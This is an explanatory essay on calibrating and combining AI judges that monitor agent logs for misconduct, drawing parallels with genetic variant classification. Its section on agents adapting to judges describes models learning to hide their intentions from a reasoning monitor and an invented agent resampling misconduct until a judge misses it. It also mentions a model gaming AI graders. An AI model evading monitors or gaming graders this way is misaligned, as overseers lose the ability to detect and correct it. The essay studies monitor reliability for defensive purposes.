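With Platt scaling, labels from the new task reduced the share of failures from 34% to 12%. With temperature scaling, they reduced it only from 13% to 9%, a difference smaller than the uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab emphasise the contrast between 34% and 9%, which compares Platt scaling without those labels to temperature scaling with them. Temperature scaling seems to help mostly by making overconfident judges less confident, which is useful on almost any task.

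Recalibration made the judges' probabilities less misleading, but even the best method lowered the average Brier score only to about 0.243, hardly better than always answering 50%. Rescaling the scores can't do much more, because it leaves their order unchanged, and these judges were poor at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. Their average area under the curve was 0.611, where guessing would give 0.5.

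Calibration borrowed from another task may harm better judges more. For the four larger open models, Platt scaling fitted on another task made 55% of transfers worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it raised the average Brier score (lower is better) by 0.052, while calibrating on 16 cases from the new task lowered the score by the same amount and made no transfer worse. Afrin and Shihab call this pattern suggestive because they tested only one model of that strength. Each transfer had only 24 test cases, so the individual results are noisy.

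The last row of the table matters most for the genetic method. If tasks differed only in how many answers were correct, the judge's likelihood ratios would stay the same, and adjusting for the new base rate would correct the probabilities. The adjustment helped in a controlled test where only the base rate changed, but on real tasks it made the probabilities worse about half the time. This suggests that the likelihood ratios change from task to task, although the adjustment estimated the new base rate from only 16 unlabelled scores and might have worked better with more. The invented company shouldn't assume that thresholds measured on software logs will hold for agents that answer email.

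Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can be guaranteed to detect a bad transfer without either labelled new cases or further assumptions. For example, a judge might give exactly the same scores on two new tasks, even though 25% of the answers are correct in one and 75% in the other. Any method that relies on those scores must give both tasks the same probability of a correct answer, so it will be wrong by at least 25 percentage points on one of them.

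Comparing the judge's accuracy on the old and new tasks doesn't help much either. Afrin and Shihab turned this comparison into a test that rejects a transfer only when the evidence against it is conclusive. Even with 1,024 labels from the new task, the test caught only 13% of bad transfers. A company with a few labels should use them to recalibrate.

It should also choose its cut-offs again after recalibrating. In one of their tests, recalibration pushed many scores below a fixed cut-off of 0.5, and the average loss from the resulting decisions rose from 0.507 to 0.728.

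### Rare misconduct and unknown base rates

An AI judge's verdict would need a likelihood ratio of about 90,000 to justify blame by itself. If the judge's top range caught 41.5% of misconduct, as in the invented example, at most 1 in 217,000 honest logs could score that high. As a rule of thumb, if none of *n* honest logs causes a false alarm, one can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 3/*n*. To show that its judge meets the limit, the company would therefore need to test about 650,000 honest logs without a single false alarm.

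The company can run the judge on 650,000 random logs and investigate only the few that score in the top range. Measuring the miss rate is harder because missed cases have low scores by definition. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, only about 1 in 80,000 logs scoring below 40 contains misconduct, and finding even one by reading logs at random could take years. Simulated misconduct is the best available substitute for real cases, but nobody knows how closely it resembles them.

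The base rate may be unknown. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions, therefore reports how often a flag would be right if 8% of cases were malicious. The 8% comes from data on malicious user requests, and the paper acknowledges that this is only a stand-in for the rate of bad behaviour by models. At that rate, the invented judge's top score would mean a 74% probability of misconduct. Stating the assumption is good practice, but a reader who overlooks it could easily mistake the 74% for a property of the judge.

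Another approach is to estimate the base rate from the judge's own verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains the correction for a judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect:

true share = (share the judge marks − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Here, a false alarm is an incorrect answer that the judge marks as correct. If a judge marks 90% of correct answers as correct, has a false alarm rate of 30%, and marks 60% of all answers as correct, then the share of answers that are actually correct is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 50%. A set of cases with human labels provides the 90% and 30% rates.

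The correction works for common events but fails for rare ones. If 1 log in 10,000 contains misconduct, the invented judge puts 1.004% of all logs in its top range. If no log does, it puts 1.000% there. The company measured the false alarm rate on 10,000 honest logs, so its estimate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points, roughly 25 times the difference between those two percentages.

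For some decisions, an upper limit on the base rate is enough. Suppose investigators read 3,000 random logs thoroughly and find no misconduct. The base rate is then probably below 1 in 1,000, so a log with a top score has at most a 3% chance of containing misconduct. The company can conclude that it shouldn't suspend a project on the score alone. This limit holds only if the investigators recognise misconduct when they see it.

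### When experts disagree about the labels

Even careful investigators will disagree about some claims, such as whether one proposal for AI safety research is better than another. In TASTE, ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals, with four researchers assigned to each. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Researchers working alone agreed with other researchers' preferences 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement rose to 68% among scores that a researcher felt strongly confident about after the discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. For the resulting 92 pairs, they estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time.

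Fable 5 did best, agreeing with the labels 60% of the time. The other models did no better than chance, including some released after Fable 5, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Opus 5, so there is no sign that newer models are catching up. With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%, so small differences between models mean little.

These percentages can be converted into likelihood ratios. If the two proposals in a pair are equally likely to be the better one, the verdict of a judge that is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 60 divided by 40, or 1.5. That is too low to count as supporting evidence on the 2018 genetic scale. A human colleague's opinion, at 77%, has a ratio of about 3.3.

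Wrong labels probably don't explain this result, although they can lower a good judge's score. Suppose the researcher who set the label and the one who checked it are equally accurate and make independent mistakes. For them to agree 77% of the time, each must be right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87% against the labels, and a judge that scored 60% would be right about 64% of the time, for a ratio of 1.7. The assumption of independent mistakes is doubtful, though. If researchers tend to make the same mistakes, they will agree on some wrong labels, and a model that judges those cases correctly will be marked wrong.

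The models failed partly because they focused on how well each proposal answered the AI safety question it came from, although the instructions told the judges not to. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. A company that examined only its judge's overall accuracy would miss this kind of problem, which a change of prompt can partly fix.

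Discussion and filtering are the best remedy so far for disputed labels, but they change what the test measures. Less than a fifth of the comparisons between proposals for the same question had strongly confident scores. A calibration based on those comparisons applies to clear cases, but reviewers most need help with unclear ones. The genetic truth sets have the same weakness because they leave out every variant still uncertain.

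Discussion can't settle every disagreement either. Baig and colleagues traced 37% of the disagreements to misreading, confusing text, unclear instructions or ignorance of earlier work, all of which a conversation can clear up. Another 23% came from different expectations about how AI systems behave, and 21% from different views of what makes research valuable. Where people disagree about values, there may be no true answer for a likelihood ratio to refer to. It is more honest then to claim something like "most of a panel of experienced researchers would prefer this proposal" and to name the panel.

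Later results can sometimes replace opinions as labels. *TasteVal* (2026) tested research judgment where experiments provide a measurable outcome, and the best model beat the expert baseline. Models may therefore be better judges of research than TASTE suggests, at least where outcomes can be measured. For much safety research, such as work on the risks of future systems, no result will arrive in time to serve as a label.

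### When the judge or the agents change

A calibration describes one version of a model. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the tests behind 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They counted a finding as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained in current models. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired. Another 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted and 6% had grown stronger.

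Judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, while their preference for their own output had strengthened. Corrections measured two years ago would therefore now be too large for length and too small for self-preference. Self-preference matters especially when a company uses the same model as both agent and judge.

The company can avoid this problem by continuing to use the version it calibrated, but only while the provider offers it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* reports that ten of the fifteen models it had used were no longer available by 17 August 2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) adds that providers can reroute or reconfigure a model during a study. It recommends recording exactly which system was tested and when, and publishing later results as dated additions instead of overwriting the old ones.

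A company can avoid forced retirement of its judge by running an open-weight model on its own computers, though it may have to accept a weaker judge. Otherwise it can keep a private set of labelled logs and compare the old and new versions on it before switching. The set needs new cases each time, because if the company keeps choosing prompts that do well on the same logs, the thresholds will gradually fit those logs and few others.

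Updates to the agents also matter, even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge flags 5% of agent A's logs and 3% of agent B's, with no false alarms. If it catches 90% of A's misconduct but only 30% of B's, the true rates are about 6% for A and 10% for B, so the agent flagged less often misbehaves more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* reports a similar reversal in a case study on biology questions. The judge was nearly useless for one of the models it assessed, and several correction methods ranked the models in the wrong order with high confidence. The paper concludes that anyone who uses one calibration for several models should have to justify it.

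### When agents adapt to the judge

The comparison with genetics is weakest here, because a DNA variant doesn't change when a laboratory starts using REVEL, whereas an AI agent can change if its developers train it with the judge's scores or keep the versions that score well. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising models for reasoning that a monitor had flagged did not stop most of the misbehaviour and taught the models to hide their intentions. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra may show a milder form of adaptation, though this is one commentator's impression, not a measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes the model as very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

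An invented example shows how quickly a calibration can become wrong when an agent adapts to the judge. Suppose a judge flags 90% of misconduct and 2% of honest work, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 45. An agent then produces 20 versions of each piece of misconduct and submits one that the judge doesn't flag, if there is one. If the judge's mistakes are independent from version to version, it flags all 20 only 12% of the time.

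| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Misconduct flagged | 90% | 12% |
| Honest work flagged | 2% | 2% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 45 | 6 |
| Likelihood ratio of no flag | 0.10 | 0.90 |

A flag is still useful evidence, but a clean result, which used to cut the odds of misconduct by a factor of ten, now barely changes them. Retesting the judge on the old labelled logs would not reveal this, because those logs come from agents that had not adapted.

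The best protection is to keep the judge's scores out of training and out of any choice between versions of an agent. This is hard, because a developer who discards the version that causes the most alerts is selecting for agents that avoid alerts, whether by behaving better or only by hiding bad behavior better. Users do the same on a small scale if they rerun flagged sessions until one passes.

A company can also have people search for misconduct that the judge misses, as OpenAI does with its red-teaming, and add what they find to the labelled set, but red teams find only the tricks they think of. It can also keep a second judge out of training and check whether the two begin to disagree, though an agent that learns to deceive one judge may deceive a similar one too. Random audits by people remain useful because they don't depend on either judge, but they catch rare misconduct slowly and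 can fail if an agent's logs mislead the human reader.

A company that suspects adaptation should stop counting low scores as evidence of honesty until new audits show otherwise. It can keep sending high scores for review, because the reduced ratio of 6 is still above the ratio of 4 that made a $20 review worthwhile.

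## Combining AI judges that share errors

If the company in the invented example ran two more language models on each log, a unanimous verdict would be far stronger evidence than a single flag only if the models made different mistakes. Language models learn from much of the same text, developers build some of them from others, and a judge sometimes sees an earlier judge's verdict. For any of these reasons, several models can misread a log of honest behavior in the same way, and a second flag then adds little evidence to the first.

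### Three judges with a ratio of 5

Suppose three judges each flag 50% of logs with misconduct and 10% of logs without it, so each flag has a likelihood ratio of 5. If the judges were conditionally independent, three flags together would have a ratio of 5 × 5 × 5, or 125.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake:

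rate at which both err = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if two equally error-prone models always err together. If two judges each have a false alarm rate of 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, they both flag 4.6% of honest logs, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. By the same calculation, they both flag 35% of logs with misconduct, compared with 25% if their errors were independent.

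The table shows invented counts for all three judges that fit these rates for every pair.

| Judges that flag the log | Per 1,000 logs with misconduct | Per 1,000 honest logs | Joint likelihood ratio | Ratio if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 280 | 32 | 8.75 | 125 |
| Two | 210 | 42 | 5 | 13.9 |
| One | 240 | 120 | 2 | 1.5 |
| None | 270 | 806 | 0.33 | 0.17 |

Three flags therefore have a ratio of 8.75. The first flag contributes a ratio of 5, the second about 1.5 and the third 1.15. From a 10% prior, the three flags raise the probability of misconduct to 49%. If the judges were independent, the ratio would be 125 and the probability would be 93%. On the 2018 genetic scale, the three flags earn three points, compared with 6.6 if the judges were independent. A log that no judge flags is also weaker evidence of honesty than it would be with independent judges.

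The correlations between pairs of judges don't determine the joint ratio for all three. If every pair still shares 46 false alarms per 1,000 honest logs, all three might share the same 46, which gives a joint ratio of 6.1, or only 10 of them, which gives 28. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that with three or more models, no statistic based on pairs can determine how often all of them fail together. The company therefore has to count the errors that all three judges share.

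### How often models share mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second collection of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, pairs agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

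Some wrong answers are tempting enough to attract anyone, so even unrelated judges would agree on errors more often than chance predicts. Such agreement is still weak evidence, because an honest log that looks suspicious to every judge can receive three flags.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, as did pairs of accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found, in 130 models, that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The study sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each one with models from other developers in its group, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains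 little of the trend.

Stronger judges can share fewer false alarms even when their errors are more correlated. Suppose each judge's false alarm rate falls from 10% to 5% while the correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.6. The share of honest logs that both judges wrongly flag then falls from 4.6% to 3.1%. But the second judge now repeats 62% of the first one's false alarms, up from 46%, so it is less useful as a check.

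Similarity also affects how models grade one another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B mark free-text answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41% for Qwen2.5-7B). A company whose judge and agent come from the same model family should expect the judge to be somewhat lenient.

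### What a panel adds

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. Each model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct label was the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, almost the same as in the invented example. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

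effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average correlation)

For the nine judges, this gives 2.2. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Its best member alone scored 71.8%. On two other sets of sentences, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

All nine models gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and that answer was wrong for 9.1% of them. If the models' errors were independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

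The number of effective votes is a useful warning that judges share errors, but it can't replace a joint likelihood ratio. The three invented judges have 1.67 effective votes, and raising 5 to that power gives 14.6, well above the joint ratio of 8.75 in the table.

A panel of AI judges can help even when the judges share errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges to check product labels for online shops. The panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 between them, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

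Choosing judges from different model families does not reliably prevent shared errors, though. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the number of effective votes fell to 1.9, and each of the three most similar pairs in the full panel combined judges from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families on true and false claims, using simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 with one kind of classifier. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another kind of classifier it rose slightly. Choosing a more accurate second judge would usually help more than choosing one from another company.

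Shared failures persist in newer models. Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. At least one model answered each of 79 science questions correctly when given options to choose from, but when Chen removed the options, every model failed the same ten. Judges that write their own assessment of a log may therefore fail together more often than multiple-choice tests suggest.

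Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) collected 265,000 answers, 50 for each question in each test run, and found that a model's answers can agree because of a shared bias or a memorised shortcut. Confident errors also recurred across providers more often than chance would predict.

Some biases affect nearly every model, so a larger panel can't average them away. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), language models and people rated how wordy other models' responses were. The models' ratings correlated at 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for the people's. If dishonest agents happened to write short logs, a whole panel could make the same mistake about them.

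A company can find some shared errors without labels. Gorbett and colleagues give each model a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that it is more than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, and if two models accept both, they must share an error. In one comparison, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove without labels that at least 11% were. The check misses every case in which both models consistently choose the wrong claim, so finding no contradictions is only weak evidence that the models share no errors.

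### When a judge has seen an earlier verdict

Even models with different weaknesses will agree if one copies the other. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some runs, the researchers told the model that the text was a revision and showed it a low earlier score, which they had chosen at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in those runs. The share of texts that Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fell by 22 percentage points.

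GPT-4.1 then judged human-labelled messages from a compliance system. Of 222 messages that an earlier model had misclassified, GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% when it worked alone and 11.3% when it saw the wrong label. In a second group, seeing a false label made GPT-4.1 switch to that label on 10.2% of the messages it otherwise got right. A second judge that sees the first judge's verdict is therefore least useful on the first judge's mistakes, which are the cases the company needs it for.

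Telling the judge to ignore the earlier verdict helped with the compliance messages but not in a test with numerical scores. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) reports a similar difficulty with judges that checked documents against an incomplete record. Three of the judges relied on the record less when the prompt warned them about it or described it as less authoritative. They then caught more of the faults they had missed because of the record, but their false alarms also returned. They seemed to switch from relying on the record to relying on the text, without weighing the two item by item. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the prompt is simpler and safer than telling the judge to ignore it.

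That may not be enough if the verdict has already influenced what is in the file. Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, examined a system that looks for illicit Bitcoin transactions. A detector gives each transaction a risk score, an AI agent gathers evidence, and a language model gives a verdict with reasons. When the researchers changed only the score, from 0.10 to 0.90, all four models tested changed their verdicts on all 24 real transactions. The prompt partly explains this, because it told the models to follow the score's risk tier, and a neutral prompt reduced the effect for some of them. But the system's usual model, Llama 3.1 8B, also followed a false score in 96% of calls where readable facts contradicted it.

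Chaughule and colleagues then hid the score from the judge. The evidence still revealed whether the score had been high, because the agent that gathered it searched differently after seeing the score. Anyone who treated the detector's score, the agent's evidence and the judge's verdict as three findings would have counted the score up to three times.

The judge's written reasons don't count as additional evidence either. In the same system, a fixed rule about linked wallets accounted for about 94% of the credit for flags, so the language model was often explaining a decision the rule had made. The model also quoted regulations that didn't apply to the case, and the system's citation check accepted them because the quoted words were real.

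A human reviewer who reads such an explanation first can also lose independence. Suppose a reviewer who sees only the log confirms 80% of the judge's correct flags and 10% of its false ones, a likelihood ratio of 8. After reading a persuasive explanation, the reviewer confirms 90% of the correct flags and 45% of the false ones, a ratio of 2. If the flag itself has a ratio of 5 and the prior probability of misconduct is 10%, a confirmed flag raises that probability to 82% under the first procedure and 53% under the second, although human agreement is recorded in both cases. The reviewer should record a verdict before reading the explanation.

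### Language models that classify variants

A laboratory can run into the same problem if it asks a language model whether a DNA variant causes disease. The model may have been trained on the variant's ClinVar entry or the papers behind it. ClinVar's classification is based on evidence, including predictor scores, that the laboratory may already have counted. Adding the model's answer as separate evidence would then count the same evidence twice.

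The overlap is easy to see in systems that look up the entry. When asked about a variant linked to Parkinson's disease, *ChatTogoVar*, which searches a variant database before it answers, gave the correct classification and cited the ClinVar entry. GPT-4o without that database placed the variant in the wrong gene. In *Precision Grounding*, GPT-4o's average accuracy score on 50 variants rose from 4.02 with web search to 4.76 with curated databases. Lookup makes these systems better at reporting what others have concluded, but repeating a conclusion adds no evidence points to it.

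Recall from training is harder to detect. *CGBench* (2025), a test based on ClinGen's expert classifications, replaced the text of scientific papers with their database identification numbers, and the models' answers were still not random. The study suggests that the models may have already known some variants' classifications, though the most detailed task required them to understand the papers.

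Memorization can also distort calibration. Suppose a model has memorized 80% of the variants in a truth set, and labels as pathogenic 95% of the memorized pathogenic variants and 5% of the memorized benign ones. For variants it hasn't memorized, the figures are 60% and 30%. Overall, it labels 88% of pathogenic variants and 10% of benign variants as pathogenic, a ratio of 8.8, or three points. For a previously unreported variant, such as the heart patient's, the true ratio is 2, or about one point. The laboratory should therefore calibrate the model on variants classified after its training data ended, and turn off database lookups during the test.

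A better use for a language model may be to find evidence that the laboratory has not yet counted. In *OtoVCE*, Ye, Wang and Chen (2026) use one to extract findings from papers about hearing loss, and use a calibrated set of rules for classification. Curators can then see which paper each finding came from and remove duplicates, but they still have to check the grades. *Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (2026) found that once models had matched the right variant to the paper, they were good at telling whether an experiment was evidence for or against the variant causing disease. They were worse at judging the strength of that evidence, which depends on how well the researchers had validated the experiment.

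### Choosing a remedy

The clinical geneticists' remedies for overlapping predictors also work for AI judges, but they have different costs.

| Remedy | Main cost | When it is justified |
|---|---|---|
| One judge, named in advance | Loses whatever the others would add | There are few labelled cases |
| A cap on the group | The limit is partly a guess | Several judges already report, and nobody has measured their joint errors |
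| A jointly calibrated ensemble | Many labelled cases, and a new calibration when any member changes | There are many similar cases, and the panel beats its best member on new ones |
| Judges given different information | Each judge sees less, and people must resolve more conflicts | Mistakes are expensive, and separate sources of evidence exist |

Naming one judge in advance is the sensible default. In the invented example, this loses less than one point of evidence, since a flag from one judge has a likelihood ratio of 5 and flags from all three have a ratio of 8.75. The company must not run all three judges and report whichever one raises a flag. At least one judge flags 730 of 1,000 logs with misconduct and 194 of 1,000 honest logs, so a flag reported this way has a ratio of only 3.8.

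A cap needs no new data, but it can give different combinations of flags the same points. In the example, a cap of three points suits three flags, but two flags would also reach it if the company assumed independence, even though they are worth only 2.2 points. Capping the total at the points given to the strongest single judge is usually safer, and it loses little evidence when the judges are as similar as these.

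Joint calibration replaces the guess with a measurement. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) predicted the accuracy of juries of similar judges. Predictions that assumed independence typically missed by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for correlated errors missed by less than one point. But it is hard to find enough joint errors to count. With 1,000 labelled logs of each kind, the invented company would see about 32 unanimous false alarms, and its ratio of 8.75 would have a cautious lower bound of about 6.5. With 100 of each, it would see about three, too few to tell a ratio of 5 from one of 20.

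Better statistics can't supply information that the judges lack. *CARE* (2026) combines judges' scores using a model of their shared influences, such as a preference for long or formal answers. But in Kohli's tests, the stable methods of weighting votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even when those methods could use the correct answers. Joint calibration can give a panel the right number of points, but the panel may get hardly more points than its best member.

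Giving the judges different information can raise their combined ratio. Suppose the company replaces the second and third log readers with one judge that sees only the changes to the files. Among logs that the first judge has flagged, the new judge flags 48% of those with misconduct and 12% of the honest ones, a ratio of 4. Multiplying this by the first judge's ratio of 5 gives 20, more than twice the ratio for three judges reading the same log. The company would still have to measure the new judge's ratio on logs the first judge has flagged, because an honest clean-up of old files might look suspicious in both the log and the file changes.

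Separation can also create more work for people. Chaughule and colleagues tried a version of the Bitcoin system that hid all scores from the judge and sent a case to a person when the judge disagreed with the wallet rule. With the model Qwen2.5 14B, all eight illicit transactions in the test reached a person, up from 45% of runs on those transactions before the change. But the share of lawful transactions that a person had to check rose from 57% to 73%, and with Llama 3.1 8B it rose to 100%. That may be acceptable for a few high-stakes cases, but a company with millions of logs would first need to give the blind judge more informative evidence.
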